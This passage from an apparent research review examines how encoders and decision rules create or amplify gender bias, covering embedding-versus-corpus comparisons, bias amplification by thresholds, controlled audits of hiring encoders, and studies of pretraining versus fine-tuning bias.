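Marginal alignment almost eliminated the parity gap on both datasets but widened the equalized odds gap because women and men had different base rates. In this version of Adult, about 6% of women and 31% of men had high incomes. A model that predicts high incomes for equal shares of both has to wrongly predict high incomes for many low-earning women, miss many high-earning men, or do some of each. Marginal alignment also increased the difference between the sexes in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 0.18 with the ordinary encoder to 0.49.

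The researchers made the base rates more unequal by removing half of the women with positive outcomes. Without this change, women's base rate on Adult would have been 11%. On the Taiwanese data, it would have been 21% instead of 12%, compared with 25% for men. A positive outcome in the Taiwanese data is a default, so the parity gap there is a difference in predicted defaults, and a positive prediction would count against the customer.

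The results also depend on the threshold, which Parikh and colleagues tuned separately for each model on validation data. With a threshold of 0.5 instead, marginal alignment reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06 on Adult and from 0.03 to 0.02 on the Taiwanese data. These reductions are less impressive than they look because few scores reached 0.5 after alignment. The model therefore predicted a negative outcome for almost everybody, which shrank both gaps.

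Stronger evidence comes from a Dutch census dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. Marginal alignment raised the equalized odds gap on this dataset from 0.05 to 0.31 at the tuned threshold and from 0.06 to 0.22 at a threshold of 0.5. On Compas and both X-ray tasks, however, it slightly reduced the gap.

The benefit of class-conditional alignment on Adult is less certain than it appears in the table. The method's equalized odds gap is 0.08 in the main results but 0.41 to 0.48 in the paper's seed-by-seed results, where gender also remained easy to predict within each outcome class. The seed-by-seed results may come from a different configuration.

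Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence against treating recoverable gender as unfairness in itself. On the Dutch data, a probe predicted gender from the class-conditional encoder with an AUC of 0.68, and the equalized odds gap was 0.03. The marginal encoder hid gender better, with an AUC of 0.52, but its equalized odds gap was ten times as large.

Some gender information can still be harmful. Class-conditional alignment made gender harder to recover and reduced accuracy only slightly, so Parikh and colleagues conclude that ordinary models contain more gender information than they need. They recommend keeping only as much as accurate predictions require.

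### The case for removing gender information

The organisation that builds an encoder often isn't the one that makes the decisions. McNamara and colleagues imagine a credit bureau that prepares data, a bank that lends and a government authority that supervises them. The bureau can't test the bank's classifier in advance, and the bank may care more about profit than fairness. If the bureau removes enough gender information, it can limit the parity gap of any classifier the bank builds from the data. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) makes the same argument for data holders who don't know which classifiers others will use. Class-conditional alignment wouldn't limit the parity gap for every classifier, and neither would testing one classifier that looks fair. McNamara and colleagues warn that a user might choose a weak classifier to make a representation look fair.

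Doubtful labels are another reason, because equalized odds and the error bound both count disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error. If the invented firm's managers did miss a third of its suitable women, the true base rate is 60% for both sexes, and a system that invited every suitable person would satisfy parity. Measured against the recorded outcomes, its error rates would be 0.20 for women and zero for men, which is the minimum the bound allows, even though every decision counted as an error would be correct.

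Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores the labels. In an experiment reported in *The Fragility of Fairness*, researchers trained 18 classifiers on each of several benchmark datasets to satisfy various fairness criteria, then calculated how far realistic measurement errors in the data could change the results. Every criterion except demographic parity was highly sensitive to these errors. By that reasoning, the rise in the equalized odds gap on Adult is bad news only if the income records are accurate for both sexes. They may well be, though managers' ratings deserve more suspicion.

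In both situations, the protection covers only populations like the one used to build the encoder, and parity alone doesn't ensure that the firm invites the right women. An employer with trustworthy labels and control of its own classifier has less to gain. It can leave the encoder unchanged and adjust the thresholds, as Parikh and colleagues also suggest.

### How decisions enlarge a small preference

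Researchers usually measure bias amplification against a model's training data or the true outcomes, as in Zhao and colleagues' 2017 cooking example. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, traces this usage to that study and to work by Leino and colleagues that first appeared in 2018. Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional measure in 2021.

A disparity can also grow when a system turns scores into decisions. Suppose a model gives every woman a 49% probability of being suitable and every man 51%. If the firm invites everyone above 50%, it invites all of the men and none of the women, although the scores differ by only two points. If the probabilities were instead spread evenly from 10% to 90%, with the same average difference, that difference would change the decision only for the few people close to the threshold. A threshold enlarges a difference between groups most when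 the difference is consistent and many scores are near the threshold. *FairProp* (2026), which studies data about networks, shows that the step that converts vectors into scores can also amplify or reduce bias.

Havinga measured the difference between probabilities and decisions in six "decision models", language models that give a probability for each of several listed answers. An application then acts on the most probable answer. One test used eight phrases that a child might have written, none with a clue to the child's gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either gender.

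In another test, a short text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. For instance, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. Perplexity's pplx-decider gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 0.65, relative to the other person. When its top answer was one of the two people, it was the stereotyped person 81% of the time.

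The enlargement was much smaller in decisions about people. Havinga used descriptions of 70 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and changed only the stated gender, age or race. Five of the six models significantly favoured women over men, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. A shift of 0.10 would raise a probability of 50% to about 52.5%. Changing "man" to "woman" altered 34 to 110 of 3,150 top answers, or 1% to 3.5%. Most of these changes favoured women, though not in every model. Some of the changes in TypeSafe's Jev may be noise, because that model doesn't always answer identical requests the same way.

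The phrases about children are weaker evidence about hiring or credit than these decisions are, because there were only eight phrases, Havinga wrote them all, and most models chose "can't tell" when they had that option. But they show how misleading an average probability can be when an application uses only the top answer.

The makers of these models advise users to act only on confident answers. Havinga tested a rule that, for questions with three options, keeps an answer only if its probability is at least two thirds. On the questions with no evidence about gender, IBM's granite-switch named a person in 347 answers, and 76% of those named the stereotyped person. The rule kept 212 of these answers, of which 85% were stereotyped. It removed about three fifths of the answers that went against the stereotype but only about a third of those that followed it. The stereotyped share also rose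 in two other models and fell in one, Liquid AI's d1, from 72% to 67%. Havinga recommends testing a model at the threshold its application will use, because a confidence rule can reduce the number of biased answers while making the answers it keeps more one-sided.

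## Comparing an embedding with the corpus that produced it

An encoder can enlarge a small gender difference in its training text, just as a decision rule can enlarge a small difference in scores. To find out whether this has happened, an auditor must compare the embedding with the corpus. A word's gender lean is a ratio of counts in the corpus but usually a difference between cosine similarities in the embedding, so the auditor must put both measures on the same scale before subtracting one from the other.

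### From counts to vectors

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, worked out what an embedding would show if it reproduced its corpus faithfully. They studied skip-gram with negative sampling, the word2vec training method behind the Google News vectors. It gives each word two vectors, one for when the word is in focus and one for when it forms part of another word's context. Levy and Goldberg had proved in 2014 that this method implicitly aims for

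w · x_c = PMI(w, x) − ln k

Here w is the vector of the word in focus, x_c is the context vector of another word x, and k is a constant chosen before training. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is ln [p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x))]. It is zero when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive when they occur together more often.

Let x be "man" and y be "woman". Subtracting the equation for "woman" from the one for "man" removes k and leaves

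w · (x_c − y_c) = ln [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)]

The right-hand side is the co-occurrence measure that Valentini and colleagues recommend, computed from counts alone, with the sign reversed so that positive numbers mean a male lean.

The left-hand side still uses context vectors, which most published embeddings leave out. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that each context vector is the word vector multiplied by a constant, λ. They can then work with word vectors alone, and define the relational inner product association (RIPA) as

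RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

When there are several gender pairs, RIPA uses the first principal component of their differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Unlike cosine similarity, RIPA keeps the length of the word vector w, which matters because length depends partly on how common the word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a word with equal PMI to "man" and "woman" can get a non-zero WEAT score simply because one of those two words is more frequent.

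The length |x − y| can also come from counts, which gives the full prediction:

predicted RIPA(w) = ln [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)] / √(λ(α − csPMI))

csPMI is PMI(man, woman) + ln p(man, woman), and λ and α are constants of the model. The researchers set λ to 1, which earlier work suggested was about right, and α to −1, which made the predicted lengths best fit the real ones.

### One word, step by step

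In the invented corpus, "architect" occurs 300 times per million for women and 360 times per million for men. Suppose these rates hold for the single words "woman" and "man".

1. The log ratio is ln(360/300) = 0.182, a slight male lean.
2. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.0003, "woman" 0.0002, and the two together 0.000001. Their PMI is ln(0.000001/0.00000006) = 2.81, and ln(0.000001) is −13.82, so csPMI is about −11.
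3. The denominator is √(−1 + 11) = 3.16, so a faithful embedding would give "architect" a RIPA of 0.182/3.16 = 0.06.
4. In the trained embedding, suppose "man" minus "woman" is (3, 1), which has a length of 3.16, and "architect" is (0.5, −0.9). The dot product is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, and the measured RIPA is 0.6/3.16 = 0.19.

The embedding puts "architect" 0.13 further towards "man" than the counts imply. This is introduced bias, with the corpus as the baseline.

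### Which words became more gendered

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia and averaged predicted and measured RIPA over ten gender pairs. Negative numbers mean a stronger association with women, and the last column shows the change in absolute value.

| Word | Predicted from corpus | Measured in embedding | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.19 | −1.05 | +0.86 |
| housekeeper | −0.13 | −0.93 | +0.80 |
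| doctor | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| architect | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| queen | −0.37 | −0.83 | +0.46 |
| ballpark | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.20 |

"Nurse" was more than five times as gendered in the embedding as expected from the corpus counts. The last column can understate the change when a word switches from one gender to the other. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the corpus and male in the embedding, a shift of 0.22, but the difference is only 0.10 if the signs are ignored.

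The change in the average depends on the type of word. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse" and "doctor", the mean absolute association rose from 0.253 to 0.450. For 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", it rose from 0.231 to 0.522. For 200 other words, drawn at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times, it went from 0.125 to 0.119, not a significant change. So the training method strengthened the stereotyped associations that people worry about most, but it did not make the vocabulary as a whole more gendered.

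The researchers attribute the extra gender bias to second-order similarity. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" end up close together because they occur in similar surroundings, even if they seldom share a sentence. In the same way, "nurse" can move towards "woman" because both occur near a third set of words. The prediction uses only direct co-occurrence, so it leaves out this effect. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce every count exactly, and the resulting approximation lets indirect links pull words together. On this account, the extra bias comes from how the encoder compresses the text, but the patterns it draws on are also in the text.

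The estimated amplification depends on λ. If λ were 0.3 instead of 1, every prediction would be about 1.8 times as large. The stereotyped words would then show no amplification, and the random words would have lost half of their association. The groups would still differ, so that finding is more reliable than the amount of amplification.

Word frequency can also distort association scores, even on shuffled text. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that using cosine is not the cause, so switching to RIPA may not remove the problem. An auditor who can retrain the embedding on a shuffled corpus can check this by computing RIPA for the same words. The association predicted from the shuffled corpus's counts is close to zero, so any sizeable RIPA score is an artefact of training.

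### Tracing a score back to documents

Another way to connect an embedding to its corpus is to change the corpus. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2019) defines a document's contribution as the embedding's WEAT effect size minus the effect size after removing that document and retraining. Retraining once for each of a million articles is impractical, so the paper estimates the result.

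Their method applies to GloVe, which learns its vectors from a table of co-occurrence counts. Each document adds its own counts to the table, so removing it is a subtraction. The method then estimates where each word's vector would settle:

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (slope without the document − slope with it)

The slope describes how the training error changes as the vector moves, and H describes how sharply the error curves. H would be far too large to invert for a whole embedding, so Brunet and colleagues hold the context vectors fixed, which lets them treat each word separately. They also need to update only the WEAT words that occur in the document.

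They tested the estimates by retraining on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The effect of removing one document is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, so they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents and averaged over several random seeds. Estimated and actual changes agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every configuration. The score changed significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen to move it and for two of the 36 random sets.

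Removing 0.07% of the *Times* articles reversed the science and arts association. Removing 10,000 articles, under 1% of the total, also cut the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the researchers had picked those articles using GloVe. Most of the articles affected the association in the way a reader would expect. For example, a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men, increased it, and a piece about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it.

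Many of the influential articles mentioned astronomy or used the word "hers". These were the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way. WEAT averages over short lists, so those words can change the result substantially. The experiment demonstrates WEAT's fragility at least as well as it demonstrates where stereotypes come from, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that 0.07% of the articles contained all the bias.

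Brunet and colleagues also computed WEAT directly on a table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero. Across 2,000 random word sets, these scores had an r² of 0.725 with the scores from GloVe, so direct counts predict much of an embedding's behaviour. But the counts were a poor guide to which documents were responsible for the measured bias. On Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents chosen using the counts reduced the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten chosen using the influence method. Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, which is more evidence that indirect co-occurrence matters.

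### Gender during training

Both 2019 studies examined finished embeddings. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, saved copies of a language model as it trained, to see when the associations appear. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The researchers trained it with three random seeds, making 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia each time.

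Linear probes trained at each saved point to tell male from female words, using 82 pairs such as "son" and "daughter", reached about 85% accuracy by the end of the first pass and 93% after three. The information also became more concentrated. One of the vector's coordinates was useless for this at first, but after about four passes it alone could classify the words with 90% accuracy. That coordinate mainly separated female words from everything else, while the information about male words stayed spread over the other coordinates.

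The researchers then measured how far 54 occupations leaned along the gender direction and compared this with simple statistics. Early in the first pass, an occupation's frequency in the corpus was the best predictor. For example, "nurse", which occurred 783 times, leaned female sooner than "receptionist", which occurred 66 times. Later, frequency stopped being predictive, and the difference between the occupation's PMI with male words and its PMI with female words became more useful.

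By about the third pass, the model's leanings had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the gender mix of US occupations, compared with 0.33 for the corpus's PMI difference. With 54 occupations, a gap that small could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the model learned something about the workforce that the counts don't reflect.

The average gender lean of the occupations kept growing for much of the training, even though the text stayed the same. An auditor who compared the corpus with the vectors after one pass and after 40 would get two different figures for the bias the encoder added, so the amount of training belongs in the report alongside the corpus.

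*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in the answers of larger models. The researchers took versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, saved during training and asked them for the gender of a worker whom a sentence referred to as "he" or "she". In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, performance on "male" and "female" answers diverged after about 80,000 training steps. Stopping there would have reduced the researchers' measure of the gap from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. They measured only answers, so the study doesn't show whether the model's vectors changed in the same way.

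### The LAION-400M audit

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. Researchers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder give similar embeddings to a picture and a matching caption. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the pictures, so the researchers could compare the whole dataset with the encoders trained on it.

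For a word such as "sailor" or "client", the data measure is the share of captions whose pictures show women, among captions that contain the word and whose pictures show only women or only men. The model measure is the word's mean cosine with a set of pictures of women minus its mean cosine with pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of all those cosines. Both measures cover 2,261 social roles and occupations that each occurred at least 100 times.

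The two measures have different units because one uses counts and the other uses cosines. Girrbach and colleagues related them by fitting a straight line across the words rather than deriving a conversion from theory. The line's R², the share of the variation in model bias that it accounts for, was between 0.57 and 0.71. They ran a similar test on two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related data, using the share of women in the pictures it produced for each word. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

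They summarise this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. R² measures how well the data predict which words lean further than others, not whether the leanings grew, so the other 30–40% can't be read as the share the encoder introduced. Suppose the data lean towards men by 10, 20 and 30 points for three occupations, and the model leans by 20, 40 and 60. A line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, although the model has doubled every gap. R² would also stay at 1 if the model added the same male lean to every occupation.

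The audit shows signs of such a shift. Words that occur about equally with women and men in the data tend to lean male in CLIP, and many words that occur mostly with women still produce mainly pictures of men in Stable Diffusion. The CLIP result is hard to interpret because the zero point on its scale depends on which pictures represent each gender. The Stable Diffusion result is easier to interpret because it compares the share of women in the data with the share in the generated pictures.

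Some of the unexplained variation comes from measurement rather than the encoder. With the same encoder and the same data, R² was higher when the test pictures came from LAION-400M than when they came from either of two other sets. The gender labels also contain errors. About 9% of the original image and caption pairs had disappeared from the web before the researchers collected them, so the audit could not count some of the examples the encoders had learned from.

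More of the bias may come from the data indirectly. A word can pick up a gender association from other words that occur with it, which the share of women in its own pictures doesn't capture. Girrbach and colleagues think modelling these indirect links is the most promising next step. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. Optimisers and the way training samples the data could also matter, but testing that would require retraining CLIP from scratch.

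### Comparing like with like

Even when bias in the data and bias in the model are measured in the same units, a gap between them can come from how the auditor matched the data to the model's outputs. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. For each occupation, they measured how far each set of pictures was from an even gender split, then subtracted the training pictures' distance from the generated pictures' distance. The model seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 percentage points on average.

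But the prompts never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the captions did. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unusual. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30% for men. Captions with a gender word therefore overstate how often the data show a woman when the caption doesn't state gender.

| Training captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
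|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those without gender words and most similar to the prompts | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because the model nearly always depicts the gender stated in a caption. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from comparing different kinds of text. The remainder may not have been added by Stable Diffusion either, since the model relies on a separate text encoder whose training data are not public.

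An auditor of a hiring encoder could make the same mistake by taking a bare sentence such as "The architect arrived" and comparing its embedding with counts from every sentence about architects. The counts should come from sentences that resemble the test sentence.

### Newer text encoders

The technology in the 2019 studies is now outdated. Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, and Gadhia and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on occupational bias still comes from embeddings of that kind. No published study appears to have repeated Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparison on a current text-embedding model. Their formula assumes one vector per word and a training method that in effect compresses a table of co-occurrence counts. Neither assumption holds for a model that turns a whole résumé into one vector, so the formula can't be applied to it directly.

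The LAION-400M audit is the closest recent equivalent because it compares learned vectors with the data that produced them, though its encoders learned from pictures and captions. Thaler et al. and Gadhia et al. compared newer language models with their training text, but they measured the text the models generated rather than their learned vectors.

Training in stages, as with OLMo 3, also makes it harder to decide which corpus to compare the model with. Gadhia and colleagues found that the model's odds of making a character a woman kept rising after the first round of fine-tuning. They reached 2.8 times the base model's odds after training on preferences between answers, and 3.1 times after a last stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers. Counting gendered words in the original web text would miss whatever caused those increases.

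If an encoder's training data are public, an auditor can fit a line across occupations as Girrbach and colleagues did. When both variables are shares of women, the slope and intercept matter as much as R², because they show whether the gaps between occupations grew and whether all the occupations shifted towards one gender. If a commercial encoder's training text is secret, the auditor can measure how strongly the encoder associates "architect" with "man" but cannot tell how much of that association it inherited from the text.

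## Changing the encoder while holding the decision data fixed

An employer that rents a commercial encoder usually can't inspect its training text, but it can run an experiment on its own records. It builds the same hiring system several times, changes only the representation, and compares the decisions. The difference between the decisions is the introduced bias. The experiment won't identify which texts caused the encoder's associations, but it measures a bias that affects applicants.

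### The controlled comparison

The auditor first fixes the applicants, their labels, the division into training and test groups, the type of classifier, the tuning procedure and the number of invitations. The auditor then builds three systems:

1. One uses the raw features. If the encoder reads the whole résumé, these should include simple word counts from the résumé as well as the columns of the form.
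2. One uses a randomly initialised encoder, which has the same architecture as the real one but has had no training.
3. One uses the trained encoder.

Suppose women's interview rate is 10 points below men's with the raw features, 11 points below with the random encoder and 18 points below with the trained one. The trained encoder adds 8 points to the gap. One of those points comes from passing the records through a large network, even an untrained one, and the other 7 depend on what the encoder learned. The auditor should also report each system's accuracy, because a random encoder scrambles its input, which can make the classifier choose almost at random and so shrink the parity gap.

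*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) shows why the random control matters. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used description-length probes to test how easily gender could be learned from each layer of several language models when the input was online biographies. Gender was easier to learn from the trained models than from random copies in the last layer, but harder in some of the layers shortly before it. An auditor who probed one of those earlier layers without a control might have attributed the gender information there to pretraining, when pretraining had partly suppressed it.

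The encoder must also stay frozen, meaning that training the classifier doesn't alter it. If the firm fine-tunes the encoder on its own labels, even an encoder that starts out random can learn the firm's biases. The comparison then tests whether pretraining still matters after the encoder has learned from the firm's data.

### Intervals over seeds and people

A single run of each system isn't enough to measure its bias. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times on the same text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They froze each copy and trained classifiers on its vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias by correlating the classifiers' gender leanings for 60 occupations with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, mostly because of differences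 between the copies of BERT, so a test of only one copy could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

Their method for calculating uncertainty, the Multi-Bootstrap, allows for chance in both the training and the choice of test cases. For a hiring audit it would work like this:

1. From the completed training runs, draw as many as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
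2. Draw the same number of people as in the test group, also with replacement.
3. Compute each system's parity gap for those people, average it over the drawn runs, and subtract one system's average from the other's.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Each draw should use the same people for both systems, and matching runs if each run of one system has a counterpart in the other.

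A result can look too certain if the analysis ignores chance variation in either the training runs or the occupations tested. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT on text with swapped pronouns in two ways, either from scratch or by giving an existing model some extra training. The average correlation was 0.19 for the models trained from scratch and 0.26 for the others. The p-value for this difference was 0.132 when the researchers resampled both training runs and occupations, 0.005 when they resampled only the training runs, and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations.

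A firm that rents an encoder has only one trained version of it, so its runs can differ only in the classifier's seed and the training split. The interval from those runs therefore applies only to that encoder, not to the method used to train it. The firm can't tell whether another encoder trained the same way would behave differently.

### A two-by-two example

The comparison so far used one set of labels. Suppose the firm has two sets for the same applicants. Its managers underrated women, while outside assessors who saw no names gave neutral ratings. The auditor trains a system for each combination of labels and representation. The table shows how many percentage points lower women's interview rate is than men's under each system.

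| | Raw features | Embedding | Added by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Biased labels | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Added by biased labels | 8 | 14 | |

From the top left to the bottom right, the gap grows by 16 points. Biased labels alone add 8 and the embedding alone adds 2, which makes 10. The other 6 points arise only when the firm uses both:

18 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 6

Such an interaction is plausible because, as in Isley and colleagues' formula, label bias does more harm when the representation responds strongly to signs of gender. Using gender helps the classifier fit biased ratings, and the embedding makes gender easier to use.

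The encoder's share of the 16 points depends on the order of the changes. An auditor who changes the labels first attributes 8 points to them and 8 to the encoder. An auditor who changes the encoder first attributes 2 points to it and 14 to the labels. Whichever change comes last gets the extra 6 points. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, which are 5 points for the encoder and 11 for the labels. This is a reasonable convention for dividing the total, but the experiment gives no evidence for choosing it over any other division.

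A firm can reduce the gap without dividing it between the two causes. Correcting the labels would cut the gap from 18 points to 4, and going back to the raw features would cut it to 10. Those reductions of 14 and 8 add up to 22 points, more than 16, because either remedy would remove the 6 points that occur only when both causes are present.

Even the size of the interaction depends on how the auditor measures change. The embedding doubles the gap when the labels are neutral and multiplies it by 1.8 when they are biased, so its proportional effect is slightly smaller with biased labels. If the auditor reports all four gaps, readers can check any of these calculations.

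Finding neutral labels is the hard part. Without them, the auditor can add known errors to the existing labels, as Isley and colleagues did, but the experiment then measures how the encoder responds to artificial errors. Demographic parity suits either version because it doesn't use the test labels.

### Pretraining or task data

Researchers disagree about whether a fine-tuned model's bias comes mainly from pretraining or from the data for its task. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, attribute it mainly to pretraining. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each of three lists of gendered words, they used the original training reviews, the same reviews without those words, and a balanced set with a male and a female version of every review, which made 63 classifiers. To measure bias, they compared each classifier's ratings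 of the test reviews with all the listed words in their male forms and then in their female forms.

The ratings differed significantly in 57 of the 63 classifiers: 41 favoured the male versions and 16 favoured the female versions. Removing or balancing the gendered words had no consistent effect on the size of the bias, but the choice of pretrained model had a large effect. Classifiers based on ALBERT were about twice as biased as those based on BERT or RoBERTa, and larger versions of a model tended to be more biased than smaller ones. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias probably came from the pretrained models rather than the reviews.

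The paper's figures suggest that the training reviews also affected the bias. With the original reviews, classifiers based on the smaller RoBERTa model rated male versions 0.0016 to 0.0020 higher than female versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the gendered words roughly halved that difference, and balancing them brought it to between −0.0002 and 0.0002. All the classifiers that the paper names as having no significant bias were trained on balanced reviews. The biases were small throughout, with an average absolute change in rating of at most 0.017. There was only one classifier for each combination, so chance in training may explain some of the differences between models.

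Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned the same smaller version of RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each of 28 occupations, they measured unequal results by dividing the true positive rate for women by the rate for men. They also measured how strongly the pretrained model associated each occupation with "she" or "he", then altered the model before fine-tuning to see whether the results changed.

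The gender gaps hardly changed when the encoder did. A model that started from random weights was less accurate than the pretrained model, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%, but the two models' gender ratios across occupations had a correlation of 0.93. A method for removing gender from the pretrained embeddings weakened their gender associations, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Gaps can grow or shrink without lowering a correlation, but Steed and colleagues also compared their spread and found little change.

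The biographies explained much more of the classifier's results than the pretrained model's associations did. Before any intervention, those associations had a correlation of 0.43 with the results. Steed and colleagues then ran a regression that included women's share of the biographies in each occupation. A 10-point increase in that share corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. A drop in the pretrained model's association for nurses as large as the one from debiasing corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. Steed and colleagues suggest that the original correlation arose because the pretraining text and the biographies reflect the same culture.

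The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Jentzsch and Turan | Steed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging film reviews | Predicting occupations |
| Measure of bias | Change in rating after swapping gendered words | Difference in accuracy between women's and men's biographies |
| Changes before fine-tuning | Seven different pretrained models | No pretraining, random noise or debiasing |
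| Changes to the task data | Removing or balancing gendered words | Balancing women and men within each occupation |
| Untrained control | No | Yes |

Their results are probably compatible. Whether a review is positive may have little to do with gender, so a classifier learns little gender bias from the reviews, and much of what remains comes from pretraining. Occupations are strongly gendered, so even a model with no pretraining can learn the pattern from hundreds of thousands of biographies. Each measure also makes a different explanation look more likely. Swapping "he" for "she" tests how a model responds to those words, which appeared many times in its pretraining data. Comparing women's and men's biographies also captures every other difference between the two sets of biographies.

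Simple changes to the task data didn't solve the problem for Steed and colleagues either. Balancing the number of women and men in each occupation left the gender ratios almost unchanged (their correlation with the original ratios was 0.94). They point out that this doesn't change how the biographies describe women and men.

In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the researchers deleted every mention of groups such as gay or Jewish people from the training data. The pretrained model still made most of its errors about the same groups, and its errors had a correlation of 0.93 with their original pattern. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09. Either pretraining or the training comments could produce the bias, so removing only one of them did little to reduce it. In the invented firm, by contrast, the labels and the encoder each worsened the other's effect.

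Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that a pretrained model's biases can persist even when the data for the new task has been debiased. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that models inherit bias from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with little loss of performance. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that some of the benefit of fine-tuning a model to reduce bias carried over after its classification layer was replaced and it was fine-tuned again on a new task.

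### When the encoder stays frozen

Fine-tuning can replace what a model learned in pretraining, but many hiring systems take vectors from a fixed encoder and train only a small classifier. Steed and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of encoder doesn't matter to a firm using such a system, particularly one with a few hundred labelled applicants. Sellam and colleagues' frozen copies of BERT are closer to this setup, and bias varied widely between them even though they were trained on the same text.

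Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that fine-tuning on occupations made gender much harder to recover from the vectors, often harder than from a random encoder's vectors. They suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may therefore come from the classification layer, but they didn't test this by measuring the classifiers' decisions. For selection rates, the classification layer can enlarge a difference that the encoder has left in the vectors, but it can't create one.

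Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four language models without changing their weights. They asked which of two workers a pronoun referred to, and measured how much more often the models chose each occupation when the pronoun was male. They tested this first by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each continuation of a sentence, then by asking a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, these leanings had a correlation of at least 0.94 between the two tests in every model.

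The researchers call this strong "bias transfer", but they make no causal claim, and the correlation does not reflect a large change in the size of the bias. In the largest Llama 3 model they tested, the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22 points to 10 when they switched to multiple-choice questions, though the same occupations still leaned the same way.

### Changing one property of an encoder

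Swapping one commercial encoder for another changes the training text, architecture, size and training method at once, so the comparison can show which encoder gives the smaller gap, but not why. Some studies change fewer of these factors or separate their effects statistically. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers 55 architectures and 26 training datasets for encoders that link images with text. It reports that the choice of dataset affected association scores independently of architecture and size.

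Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on the same copy of English Wikipedia, using seven vector lengths from 20 to 1,000. They ran eight WEAT tests on each set of embeddings. The table gives the average score over the seven lengths for the three tests that involve gender, with the standard deviation in brackets.

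| Test | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 1.85 (0.04) | −0.49 (0.30) |
| Maths and arts, male and female words | 1.40 (0.49) | −0.19 (0.18) |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.26 (0.36) | −0.18 (0.27) |

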